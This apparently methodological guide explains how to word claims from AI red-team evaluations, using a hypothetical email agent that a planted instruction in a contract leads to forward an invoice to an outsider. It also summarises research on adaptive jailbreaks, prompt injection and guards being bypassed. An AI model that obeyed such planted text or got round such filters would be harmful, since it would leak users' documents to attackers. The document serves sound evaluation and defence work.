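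None of this requires a random sample or hundreds of runs, so a pilot can do it. If the extra runs went as above, the team could write: "With the filter off, an outsider who sends a contract can make this version of the agent forward an invoice to an address the outsider chooses. It did so in five of five further runs, and in none of five runs without the planted text." It would be fair to call this a vulnerability, but the runs would not show how often the attack works with other documents.

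### Cases where the word may not fit

An attack can succeed in a test because the set-up lacks protections that the product has. Palia and colleagues warn that a simulated tool may leave out access controls that would largely determine how the real product behaves. Suppose the test's mail tool sends to any address, while the product's mail server blocks messages to strangers. In the test, the agent obeyed the planted text and the invoice was sent, but the product's server would have blocked it. The team has found a weakness in how the agent handles documents. To call it a vulnerability in the product, the team would have to repeat the attack against the real mail server or a faithful copy of its rules.

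A vulnerability claim from a test with safeguards switched off is sound if it names that configuration. Developers have good reasons to test this way, because it shows how much protection the safeguards add. But it is a mistake to report the result as a vulnerability in a product whose safeguards are always on. Some systems, though, are normally used without safeguards. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, note that models people run on their own computers lack the moderation and abuse detection that protect models behind a company's interface. For these models, a successful attack on the bare model does show a vulnerability in the system people use.

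For each defence in their audit, Pratap and colleagues identified the condition it relies on, predicted how the defence would behave if an attack violated that condition, and tested the prediction on six open models with 100 jailbreak prompts. When such a prediction holds, researchers have evidence about the weakness behind a failure, so they know where to look for other failures.

An effect that a team sees once and cannot reproduce is harder to judge. A language model's responses vary, so failing to reproduce an effect does not show that the original result was an error. If an attack works 5% of the time, there is a 36% chance that 20 further attempts will all fail. If it works 1% of the time, the team needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it again. The model or its settings may also have changed since the first result.

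The original records determine what the team can claim. If they show that the invoice went to an address that appeared only in the planted text, they are strong evidence of both the effect and its cause, and the team can accurately write "the agent did this once, and we could not reproduce it in 20 further runs". The team could also say that the tested version was vulnerable at the time, though a careful author would mention the failed attempts in the same sentence. If the only evidence is a judge's flag or a screenshot, nobody can rule out a fault in the test, and "unconfirmed report" is a better description.

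Repetition by the same team is also weaker evidence than reproduction by another team, because a fault in the team's harness can repeat as reliably as a real effect. The testing company Promptfoo has an entry in its public vulnerability database on two safety classifiers, with failure rates of 13.6% and 11.1% on new adversarial prompts. Promptfoo states in the entry that the findings come from a research paper and that it does not claim to have reproduced them independently. Readers who know only that the entry is in a vulnerability database would miss this limit.

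A harmless output mislabeled "harmful" does not support the word "vulnerability". The search for refusal phrases that Wan and colleagues tested is case-sensitive, so even a refusal that uses a listed phrase can count as a successful attack if its capitalization differs. The two email scenarios in which the agent used its tools for the user's own task are also examples of this mislabeling. Somebody has to read the output before a single flag can show that a vulnerability exists, whereas a rate can still be useful with a few wrong labels if the author knows how often they occur.

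### Why one success outweighs many failures

One successful attack can show that a system still gives harmful help through at least one route. A claim of safety needs evidence about the whole system, including its filters, its permissions and the other routes an attacker could use, because a failed attack shows only that one attempt did not work, and the attacker can try another.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, builds this asymmetry into its verdicts. Evidence that a system violated a required condition makes the claim "refuted". Evidence that is too thin or unreliable leaves the claim "unresolved", and the framework states that "unresolved" does not mean safe. A claim about a rate is "supported" only if the upper end of the statistical uncertainty is at or below a limit set before the test. With no failures, supporting a limit of 10% takes 29 trials, and supporting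 a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995.

The asymmetry depends on the wording of the safety claim. One forwarded invoice refutes "the agent never sends documents to strangers" but not "the agent does so in at most 10% of such attacks". By the same calculation, a team could still support the 10% limit with one failure in 46 independent trials. An author who cites a single successful attack against a safety claim should therefore check whether the claim was "never" or "rarely".

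A mathematical argument can also show that a vulnerability exists, with the same limit as a single example. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* considers safeguards that rely on information anyone can copy, such as a user's statement that she is a nurse, which an attacker can type just as easily. The paper derives the minimum help that attackers will get in the worst case if the model keeps giving useful answers. It argues that a trusted credential could reduce the problem because it is hard to copy.

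*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) gives a result in which a guard makes infinitely many errors, but points out that this sets no minimum for the average error rate and doesn't determine how likely or costly a successful attack is. For comparison, infinitely many whole numbers are powers of 10, but only seven of the first million are.

In CAISI's competition, attackers hijacked all 13 models, so "vulnerable", used as an existence claim, may apply to every agent and distinguish none of them. That is a good reason to avoid writing just "the agent is vulnerable", but a weaker objection to "an outsider who sends one contract can make the agent forward an invoice". The owner can learn from the longer sentence which attacker to worry about, what could be lost and where to start on a repair.

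### How AVID grades reports

AVID divides its records into reports, each of which describes one concrete occurrence with evidence, and vulnerabilities, which describe recurring failure modes. It grades reports by how much quantitative evidence they contain:

- An issue is a qualitative evaluation based on one sample or a handful.
- An advisory is a qualitative evaluation based on several incidents.
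- A measurement is a quantitative evaluation with data and a metric.
- A detection is a measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical.

By these definitions, the email team's case is an issue but would not be a vulnerability record, because one document does not show that the failure recurs. AVID applies this distinction strictly in its current release, which prioritizes reports and has no new vulnerability records yet.

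This appears to conflict with the ordinary security practice of calling something a vulnerability after one demonstration. In conventional software, one demonstration often implies recurrence because the same input to the same program usually gives the same result. A language model may give different results for the same input. Reproducing the attack shows that the exploit works repeatedly, but it doesn't show that other documents would also work, as "recurring failure mode" suggests to many readers. An author can avoid the dispute by saying what recurred.

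The title of a database entry can make a stronger claim than its grade. For example, AVID lists "Google Gemini G-Suite Prompt Injection Vulnerability" with the grade "issue". Repeating the title without the grade overstates the evidence relative to AVID's classification.

The grades measure how quantitative the evidence is, not how sound it is. AVID gives the grade "measurement" to a series of results from Garak, the scanner whose built-in judges Erez and colleagues found unreliable in many categories. A percentage from an unchecked judge can therefore receive a higher grade than one invoice that somebody traced to a stranger's address, even though the invoice is better evidence for an existence claim.

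### Matching the evidence to a decision

Whether the evidence is sufficient also depends on how it will be used. Palia and colleagues recommend starting with the decision, then stating the claim it requires, and then asking whether the evidence supports that claim. In their most serious example, one verified case of a model giving usable help with a chemical weapon may justify restricting access, and knowing the failure rate would add little to that decision. The same case would not help anyone choose between two models.

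For the email team, this gives different answers for different decisions.

| Decision | Evidence it needs | What the pilot provides |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the agent or restrict its forwarding tool | One verified failure with serious consequences | Enough, if a leaked invoice is serious for the company |
| Rely on the filter to stop this attack | Repeated runs of the attack with and without the filter, including reworded versions | A promising first result |
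| Choose between this agent and another | The same scenarios, attacker and scoring for both | Nothing, because the team tested one agent |
| Tell customers how often attacks succeed | A defined population of attacks and a sample from it | Nothing usable |
| Connect the agent to real mailboxes | Tests of outcomes in the actual product, limits on access, assumptions about exposure, and monitoring | One reason to wait, and little evidence for going ahead |

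The paper draws on practitioners' experience and 12 illustrative kinds of product, from shopping to clinical documentation, and is not presented as a systematic study. It offers no evidence that teams who follow this procedure make better decisions. Its reasoning is still sound for severe failures, where one repeat can be worse than the effort of fixing the problem.

One example is less helpful for minor failures. A team with 50 verified failures, most of them harmless greetings to strangers, needs some idea of how often each will occur to decide what to repair first. A repair can also cause problems. If the email team blocks all forwarding to outside addresses, it stops this attack, but it also stops users who need to send an invoice to a client. A narrower restriction, such as asking the user to confirm each new recipient, is easier to justify when the only evidence is one document.

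## Robustness: what a low or zero count supports

Calling an agent robust is a claim about a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has tried. The email team's draft summary called the agent robust only because no attack succeeded in 10 scenarios with the filter on.

### A claim about untried attacks

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) expect a strong defence to withstand existing attacks and future ones within its threat model. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), in computer security generally, a defence counts as robust if the strongest human attackers, with plenty of computing power, cannot reliably get past it. Language model researchers often use the word more loosely. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a model's ability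 to stay safe despite adversarial inputs, a definition that does not specify which inputs.

Several weaker findings can be mistaken for robustness. "No effect observed" describes only the runs. An agent that handles 9,999 of 10,000 ordinary emails properly is reliable on average, but an attacker will look for more emails like the one it mishandled. Resistance to a fixed public set of attacks is closer to robustness, but developers can prepare for those attacks and attackers can try others. Nasr and colleagues observe that such sets contain prompts that worked against some earlier model when the sets were published.

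A robustness claim therefore needs to state which attacks it covers. Athalye and colleagues give the example of a claim that an image classifier stays 90% accurate when an attacker with full access to the model changes no pixel by more than 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. Anyone can test this claim by trying to push the accuracy below 90% within those limits. Emails have no comparable numerical limit, so the email team would have to describe the attacks in words, such as "documents from an outsider who knows how the filter works and can send up to 10 of them".

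Researchers disagree about whether the boundary should include the attacker's computing budget. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to cap that budget artificially. They regard two defences as equally robust even if an attack takes one second to build against one and ten seconds against the other. By contrast, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks the safeguards of four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. A claim about cost is useful to a company whose likely attackers are petty fraudsters, but it goes out of date when attacks get cheaper. An author who limits the attacker's budget should give the limit in the same sentence as the result.

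### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works. If the developers then change the defence, Athalye and colleagues expect a new attack on the changed version. The email team wrote its 10 documents before it had a filter, so the rerun did not include an adaptive attack.

Research on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after changes too slight for a person to notice, showed why adaptive attacks matter. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference. Seven worked by withholding the feedback that an attacker's software uses to improve an attack, and the researchers got around all seven, though they succeeded only 45% of the time against one. They could not weaken the claims for the other two, which still classified 47% and 15% of attacked images correctly within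 stated limits. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then circumvented 13 more defences, even though the original evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks. Defences for language models have followed the same pattern. Nasr and colleagues got past 12, with success rates above 90% for most, although the original evaluations had reported rates near zero for the majority.

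An adaptive attack can also fail because it is a poor attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compares adaptive and non-adaptive versions of three attacks on eight defences. The non-adaptive version did better in eight of the 24 pairings. The paper suggests that some defences may give the attack software poor feedback but remain weak against a better attack. An author should therefore report the highest success rate that any attack reached, adaptive or not.

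Faulty attack software can also produce a low count. Beyer and colleagues found that mishandling one kind of whitespace lowered one attack's success rate by 28%. Anyone who saw only the results could have mistaken this drop for robustness in the model.

*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) reports that its defence held in 94% of cases against a fixed set of attacks and in 87% against an adaptive attacker. It also gives most of what a reader needs to interpret those figures: the model that drove the attack, the number of scenarios, the attacker's budget and how much the attacker could see. With only 30 scenarios, the 95% interval around the 87% runs from about 70% to 95%, so the result does not show how much adapting helped the attacker.

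### What zero out of ten rules out

A count of zero still limits how high the success rate could plausibly be. As in the formula for repeated attempts, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n, where p is the success rate. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, the upper limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is about 26% for zero successes in 10 attacks, 3% for zero in 100 and 1% for zero in 300.

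A limit of 26% means that zero successes in 10 attempts would be unlikely if the rate were higher, not that the rate is probably near 26%. An agent that obeys one planted document in four would still obey none of 10 about 6% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the attacks are an independent random sample from the class in the claim. Anthropic reported zero successes in 129 browser scenarios for Claude Opus 5, which would give an upper limit of 2.3% on that assumption. The email team's 26% limit is too favorable to the filter because the team chose the documents itself. The limit also doesn't apply to an attacker who has studied the filter, because that attacker will send other kinds of documents, so testing more of the old ones would not help.

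### How much a clean test can show

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should shift a reader's beliefs, and argues that safety tests are far from worthless. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model: that it produces harmful output at some elevated rate p, or at half that rate. A clean result on n independent prompts is less likely at the higher rate, and the ratio of the two likelihoods is

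[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts. With that many prompts, the ratio is about 0.07 if p is 1%, so a clean result cuts the odds to about a fourteenth of their prior value. If p is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, so the odds fall by only about 23%.

The number of prompts needed therefore depends on how rare the harm is.

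| What a clean result should achieve | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be less than 5% likely if the rate is p | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds of the higher rate tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds of the higher rate a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur chooses the row according to how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts with even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs the hundredfold cut. For harms rarer than about one in 70,000 prompts, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds, so Kaur concludes that the safety claim needs other kinds of evidence.

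Kaur then checked the sizes of eight published test suites, which range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough to meet the 5% standard at a harm rate of 1%, but none is large enough at 0.1%. Comparing two models takes more data. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts per model, more than any of the suites has. Two of the suites do not measure harmful output, since one tests whether models refuse safe requests and the other is a multiple-choice quiz. The harm rates are also assumptions, so the audit shows only what suites of these sizes could support and does not measure any model's safety.

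Kaur finds that, with 520 prompts and a harm rate p above about 0.13%, a clean result is stronger evidence than one observed harm about whether the rate is p or half of p. This appears to contradict the idea that a single failure outweighs many clean runs, but it applies only to the choice between those two rates. At p = 1%, a tester would expect about five harms at the higher rate and two or three at the lower one, so seeing only one also favours the lower rate, though less strongly than seeing none. Kaur agrees that a reproduced failure shows that the model can fail, a possibility that no clean result can rule out.

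Kaur points out that finding zero harms on the tested prompts puts no limit on harm elsewhere unless something connects those prompts to real use. In a comparison with 9,089 real chatbot queries, prompts from two benchmarks resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, and real attacks may look more like the benchmark prompts.

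With human testers, it is also harder to decide what counts as a trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the previous reply, has run one campaign, which Kaur counts as one trial. With n = 1, the zero-event formula gives an upper limit of 95%. Counting each message as a trial (n = 100) would lower that limit to 3%.

One campaign can still be strong evidence if it breaks weak systems much more often than acceptable ones. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so if it fails to break a system, the odds that the system is weak fall by a factor of nine. If it instead broke 85% of acceptable systems, a failure would cut those odds by only a third. To estimate the 90%, testers need a positive control, a system they already know is weak. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often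 their attacks succeed against them. The rate for acceptable systems is harder to estimate because someone first has to establish that a system is acceptable.

### A filter with little to stop

The email team can use the agent without its filter as a control. The attack had an effect on that agent in only one of the 10 scenarios, so the attack's failure in the other nine can't be attributed to the filter.

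To estimate what share of otherwise successful attacks the filter misses, the team must count only attacks that succeed without it. The team has one such attack, and the filter stopped it. With zero misses in one trial, the upper limit on the miss rate is 95%, because a filter that stops only one in 20 of these attacks would still have a 5% chance of stopping the one tested.

Directly comparing runs with and without the filter is no more convincing. In one scenario the attack succeeded without the filter and failed with it, and in none did the reverse happen. If the filter did nothing and results varied between runs, a single change would favour the filter half the time, but five changes would all favour it only one time in 32. If the attack succeeds in one scenario in 10 without the filter, the team would need about 50 scenarios to find five where it does. The team should also rerun those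 five without the filter alongside the filtered runs, because an attack that worked once may fail the next time anyway.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studied guards that screen requests before a model sees them, and a low baseline caused the same difficulty there. One of the models refused most harmful requests by itself. Image requests to it succeeded 6% of the time without a guard and 4% with a text-only guard. The guard could not have caused that fall, because it cannot read images and it blocked none of the 100 requests. A higher baseline made the difference between guards visible on another model, where image requests succeeded 60% of the time without a guard. Two text-only guards left the rate at 59% and 61%, while a guard that reads images cut it to 2%.

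They also counted how many refusals came from the guard and how many from the model behind it. An evaluator can easily tell the two apart because the guard replaces the model's answer with a fixed message. They tested the same guard in three settings, with 100 harmful requests for each combination of model and disguise.

| What the guard could read | Blocked by the guard | Refused by the model | Guard's share of refusals |
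|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

A guard in real use would not see the plain request, because the disguise is meant to hide it. An ordinary results table would still describe all three settings the same way.

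The share describes how the refusals were divided, not how much harm the guard prevented, because the model might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. Measuring prevention requires matched runs without the guard. Compared with those runs, the guard lowered attack success by 9 to 20 percentage points when it read what the attacker sent, and by 38 to 59 points when it read the plain request. The guard helps, but testing it on the plain request is unrealistic and exaggerates its benefit by a factor of three to six.

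A defence can also bring the count of successful attacks to zero by refusing every request. The configuration with the best safety figure in the same study refused 74% to 100% of harmless requests on Google's Gemini models.

### One guard and two attacks

Even a large drop from a high baseline may apply to only one kind of attack. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a guard model cut the success rate of one attack from 74% to 3%, but a second attack, which worked differently, succeeded against the same guard 19% of the time. The intervals around the two guarded rates (2% to 6% and 15% to 24%) do not overlap. Greater effort cannot explain the second attack's higher success rate, because that attack used a median of 24 candidate prompts per harmful request, compared with 720 for the first.

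The second attack was also much weaker against the undefended model, where it succeeded 22% of the time. The guard therefore seemed to stop nearly everything in the first test and very little in the second, where the rate went from 22% to 19%. The paper notes that 81% of the second attack's attempts still failed against the guard, but 78% failed with no guard at all. (The attacks searched separately in each condition, so subtracting the rates gives only a rough idea of the guard's effect.)

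Other safeguards in the study depended on the attack even more. A filter for improbable text blocked all 100 prompts of one kind and none of the 100 of another kind. On Llama 2 7B, a detector blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but nearly all of those would have failed without it. The paper concludes that a safeguard's measured strength is specific to a particular combination of safeguards, attacker and model.

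With all seven safeguards switched on, none of 300 attempts against Llama 2 succeeded. The paper reports this as "no successful attack found within the stated search budget" rather than as a measured zero. That wording is sensible because the 300 attempts consisted of three tries at each of 100 harmful requests. The upper limit on the success rate is 1% if all 300 are independent and about 3% if repeats of the same request always have the same result. Each test also used a single attack method, while a real attacker could switch. The study covers two small, older models and single-message attacks, so its percentages do not transfer to current products.

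### The resilience gap

A team can avoid a claim about untried attacks by reporting how much a known set of attacks changes a system's behaviour. MLCommons, an organisation that develops shared AI benchmarks, does this with a measure it calls the resilience gap. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, define it as

resilience gap = safe rate without attacks − safe rate under attack

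The safe rate is the share of responses that do not violate the benchmark's rules. Goel and colleagues gave 39 text systems hazardous requests, then rewrote the requests with publicly known jailbreaks. The average safe rate fell from 79.9% to 60.1%.

A system that is often unsafe before the attacks can still have a small gap, so a small gap does not necessarily mean the system is safe. Of the 12 hazard categories, sexual content had the smallest gap, at 6 percentage points, but also the lowest safe rate both before the attacks (59%) and under them (53%). Goel and colleagues report both rates as well as the gap, and an author who quotes the gap should also give both rates.

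The judge's errors may account for part of the gap. On a test set that included the attack prompts, the judge passed 17.1% of violating responses as safe and flagged 29.7% of safe ones as violations. At that false-flag rate, even perfectly safe systems would average only about 70% in the test without attacks, but the measured average was 80%. The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe responses there than on its test set. Its error rate may differ between the two conditions even though the judge is the same, so some of the apparent fall in safety could be extra false flags.

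The gap also depends on which attacks go into the average. Every attack has equal weight, so adding weak ones shrinks the gap even when the systems don't change. Goel and colleagues describe this version as a draft and say it does not assess risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

### Wording for a null result

An author can choose the wording for a clean result by starting from the evidence.

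| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "We observed no forwarded documents in 10 scenarios with the filter on." | Records that confirm the attack was present and no document left |
| "The 95% upper limit on the success rate for this class of document is 3%." | About 100 independent documents, drawn from a class that the report defines, with no successes |
| "The filter stopped 18 of 20 attacks that work without it." | The same attacks with and without the filter, repeated enough to separate its effect from chance |
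| "Two testers who knew how the filter works found no successful attack in 40 hours." | Adaptive attacks, a record of the effort, and a control that the testers can break |
| "On this public set of attacks, the safe rate fell from 95% to 90%." | Matched requests with and without attacks, and a judge that somebody has checked in both conditions |
| "The agent is robust to documents from outsiders who know its defences." | Repeated failure by several strong adaptive attackers with different methods, on the complete product, or a design that rules out the effect |

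Tests alone will rarely justify the last wording, but a system's design sometimes can. If the mail server rejects every message to an address outside the company, no planted text can make the agent email an invoice to a stranger. The team would still have to check that the rule works and that the agent cannot change it. The resulting claim would cover only outgoing email, not other routes such as a shared folder that outsiders can open.

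The email team's evidence supports only the kind of wording in the first row. The team could write: "With the filter on, we observed no effect in 10 scenarios. Without it, the attack had worked in one of them. We did not test attacks designed to get past the filter."

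## Rules and records that limit wording

The email team's first draft used "attack success rate", "vulnerable" and "robust" because nobody had to justify those words before using them. A wording rule creates that obligation. It names a term, the evidence an author needs before using it, the wording to use in the meantime, and the person who may grant an exception. A rule for the team's first term might read:

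Authors may write "attack success rate" only if the report defines the attacks the rate covers, the team fixed the number of attempts beforehand, and someone has checked the judge. Until then, authors should write "flagged runs" for the judge's labels and "confirmed effects" for what the records show. The head of evaluation may grant written exceptions, but not for their own reports.

The substitute wording matters because an author who has only a ban will either leave the result out or invent another word for the same claim. Exceptions are sometimes reasonable. For example, a report that compares its results with a published benchmark may have to use the benchmark's name for the metric. If the team records each exception and the reason for it, readers can see how often the team breaks its own rule.

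Most documented examples of such rules come from outside adversarial testing. They were meant to control claims about financial software, brain scans, medical records, the inner workings of language models and an automated investor.

### What a rule permits

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Axient*, deals with financial software that runs partly on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions. A test of such software may cover one piece of code, while its developer would like to announce that the whole service works, from the user's click to the final audit. Nechepurenko pairs each kind of evidence with a sentence it allows and a stronger one it does not. Three of the pairs, slightly reworded, are:

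| Evidence | Allowed | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| A local test | "The local test passed." | "The protocol is validated end to end." |
| Two clean copies of the evidence package | "The package rebuilt reproducibly under the stated policy." | "Production is deterministic." |
| A full replay and an independent review | "The scoped local end-to-end claim passed." | "The system is safe for production." |

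Even the strongest evidence in the table supports only a claim about the local set-up. More local tests would not justify the wording "safe for production", because production is a different environment.

A claim gets stronger wording only if it meets every condition for that wording, and a condition whose status is unknown counts as unmet. Nechepurenko contrasts this with a weighted score, in which good results on some conditions can hide a failure on another. Suppose "attack success rate" has six equally weighted conditions and a pass mark of 80%. Under the weighted score, a team that meets five of them gets 83% and may use the term, even if the unmet condition is that somebody checked the judge.

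Nechepurenko also separates claims that new evidence can overturn from those it can't. "The agent forwarded an invoice in this run" remains true no matter how many later attacks fail. "We observed no forwarded documents" may become false after one more run, so a rule for null results should require the author to state which runs the claim covers.

A table of permitted sentences does not tell readers what became of the claims that the team wanted to make and couldn't. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, records this with a verdict on each claim. The system under audit was an automated investor that divides money among ten assets in a simulated market and contains no language model. Each ledger row gives a claim, the evidence for it, one of four verdicts, and the boundary within which the verdict holds:

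- Supported: the evidence supports the claim inside its boundary.
- Unsupported: the evidence conflicts with the claim, or the claim lacks a condition it depends on.
- Unresolved: the experiment cannot tell the competing explanations apart.
- Not evaluated: nobody ran an experiment.

"Unresolved" is the verdict authors are most likely to misreport. In Alzahrani's study, the investor has a detector that judges whether the market is rising, stagnant or in crisis, and a generator that uses this information to produce possible returns. When Alzahrani replaced the detector's guesses with the true state of the market, performance did not measurably improve. A better detector might still help, because the generator lost most of the information it received and could have hidden any benefit. It reproduced only 29% of the true difference in average returns between rising markets and crises. Alzahrani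 therefore records the claim as unresolved, and stresses that this is neither a weak form of "supported" nor a clearance.

Another claim was that the investor's built-in check certifies the quality of its decisions. Alzahrani found that the check's score does not identify the risk it is supposed to limit, so the claim is unsupported. With the check bypassed, the largest loss from a peak was 9.9%, the lowest of the attacks tested, so nobody watching the results would have noticed that the check was missing.

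"Unsupported" covers both claims that the data contradict and claims that lack a sound basis, and an AI safety report should separate the two. Readers should reject "the agent never sends documents to strangers", because the email pilot contradicts it, but wait for better evidence on "25% attack success rate". A fifth verdict, "contradicted", would show the difference, as "refuted" does in R-BED.

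### What a ledger records

An analyst copied the email team's "25%" into a table with no room for notes and left out its limits. A claim ledger prevents this by keeping a number, its limits and its permitted wording in one record. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, built such a ledger for language models that draft statistical reports. Software creates the entries from finished results and inserts the numbers into the report, and the model writes only the sentences that connect them.

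Their sample entry comes from brain scans of 428 people, 248 of them obese. A first analysis found 10,041 connections between brain regions that differed between the obese group and the rest. After the analysis also took account of each person's body mass index, only eight remained. The researchers had used body mass index to form the groups in the first place, so the group label added almost nothing to it. The entry contains:

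- the source of the result in the analysis
- both counts and the 99.9% drop between them
- a label for the risk of confusing the group with the measure that defines it
- the permitted strength, which is "cautious"
- two forbidden phrases, "independent obesity effect" and "obesity-specific mechanism"

Keeping both counts in one entry matters more than forbidding phrases. A writer who saw only the 10,041 could copy it accurately and still mislead readers. The email team would likewise put "six flags" and "four of them false" in one entry, so anyone quoting the first would also see the second.

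A team also has to keep track of the claims it has dropped, because old figures remain in slides and earlier drafts. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a research programme on how language models internally represent moral questions and refusals. A number may appear in a draft only if it has a row in the programme's ledger. The programme also keeps a register that lists withdrawn claims beside their replacements, so that nobody presents them as findings again.

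One figure, +0.82, was withdrawn because the researchers had measured it at a layer of the network where Llama's answer was already determined. It had seemed to show that Llama's refusals had a property that another model's lacked. At an earlier layer, the value was −0.28, and most of the difference between the two models disappeared. The register keeps +0.82 with that correction. The programme can also block a disputed number but allow the claim if the direction of the result is secure.

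These rules and records did not catch an error in one of the programme's published papers. The paper had reported a ratio of 7 to 15 between late and early layers on a measure of fragility, which fell to about 2 after a correction for scale. A fresh re-read after publication found the problem, and Reblitz-Richardson does not claim that the written protocol would have found it earlier. There is also no estimate of how many other errors the protocol missed. If a result recorded in the ledger is wrong, sentences that match it will repeat the mistake.

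### Whether the rules reduce overclaiming

Nechepurenko's case study tests the evidence records. It does not test whether authors who follow the language table write more carefully, though two of the other projects come closer to doing so.

Fan, Li and colleagues gave the same brain-scan results to seven drafting systems and counted the sentences that contained a strong term, such as "robust" or "conclusive", without a hedge such as "may". Free writing averaged 2.95 such sentences per report, and the full ledger system averaged 0.75. A version with the ledger and automatic numbers but no wording policy averaged 1.40, so adding the policy nearly halved the count.

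Four reviewers who did not know which system wrote each text agreed on the order. They counted an average of 2.55 violations in free writing and 0.60 with the ledger. But all the reviewers belonged to the research team, and each average in the automatic count comes from 20 reports on only two sets of results. Summaries of clinical trials are short, and strong sentences were so rare in them that the policy had almost nothing to reduce.

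Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ProCARE*, tested a system that analyses medical records and writes up the findings. The system checks each factual claim in two ways before adding it to the report. It first traces the claim to a result, the code, the data or a stated assumption. It then compares the claim's type and wording with a policy for its level of evidence. A descriptive analysis might support "patients on this drug had fewer readmissions" but not "this drug prevents readmissions". The system removes a claim that fails or rewrites it as a limitation.

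| System | Claims without support | Claims with wording beyond the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro by itself | 27% | 15% |
| Claude Code | 16% | 12% |
| Codex | 14% | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with a required record of the evidence for each claim | 11% | 8% |
| ProCARE, which also uses Gemini 3 Pro | 6% | 3% |

The fourth row suggests that having to record the evidence may help even when nothing blocks a bad claim. This is only suggestive, because the extra instructions also changed other things, and the model's code ran successfully far more often.

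When Fan, Han and colleagues removed the evidence certificates that ProCARE uses for these checks, the share of unsupported claims rose from 6% to 26%. That is higher than the share for Codex, which never had certificates, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much certificates would help a good agent. The scoring also uses the same description of the data as ProCARE, an overlap the researchers acknowledge they reduced but did not eliminate. The 36 tasks come from 12 research questions about one hospital's liver cancer patients.

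Both experiments tested language models that follow instructions. Human authors have managers, deadlines and results they hope for, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for them.

### From evidence to wording

A table for AI safety reports can add a column, missing from the *Axient* table, that lists the evidence needed to use the stronger wording. The author can then gather that evidence instead of arguing about a word.

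| Evidence held | Wording allowed | Wording withheld | What would unlock it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags from a judge that nobody has checked | "The harness flagged 6 of 24 runs." | "Six attacks succeeded." | A review of the flagged runs and a sample of the others |
| A confirmed effect in a pilot | "The agent forwarded an invoice in both runs, as the planted text instructed." | "The agent has a vulnerability." | Reruns without the planted text, and a stated threat model and policy |
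| A confirmed and reproduced vulnerability with the filter off | "With the filter off, an outsider can make this version forward an invoice." | "The product is vulnerable." | The same attack on the product as customers use it |
| Confirmed counts from scenarios that the team chose | "The attack worked in 1 of the 10 scenarios in which it arrived." | "The attack success rate is 10%." | A confirmatory evaluation on a defined class of attacks |
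| No effect with a filter on, when few attacks worked without it | "We observed no effect in 10 scenarios." | "The filter makes the agent robust." | Many attacks that work without the filter, and adaptive attacks |
| An estimate that changes greatly with the scoring rule | Every estimate, each with its scoring rule | One headline figure | Tasks on which the choice of rule makes little difference |
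| Harmful actions in a simulation | "The model attacked simulated targets." | "The model attacked software projects." | Records of an attack outside the simulation |

### The email pilot, rewritten

The team's draft was "25% attack success rate; the agent is vulnerable; the filter makes it robust." A ledger entry for the main finding could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With the filter off, the agent forwarded an invoice to an outsider, as a planted instruction told it to. |
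| Source | Pilot logs, with a reviewer's notes on every run |
| Counts | 24 runs of 12 scenarios; delivery in 20 runs of 10 scenarios; 6 flags, 4 of them false; confirmed effects in 2 runs of 1 scenario |
| Verdict | Supported |
| Boundary | One contract, one version of the agent, filter off |
| Strength | A plain statement that it happened, without "may" or "potentially" |
| Wording withheld | "Attack success rate", "vulnerable", "one in four attacks" |
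| What would unlock it | For "vulnerable", five reruns with the planted text and five without it, and a written policy on outgoing documents. For "attack success rate", a confirmatory evaluation. |
| Withdrawn claim | "25% attack success rate", because it counted false flags as successes and included runs in which no attack arrived |
| Exceptions | None |

The claims about the filter need their own entries. "The filter stopped the attack" is unresolved because only one attack had worked without the filter. "The agent resists attackers who know about the filter" has the verdict "not evaluated".

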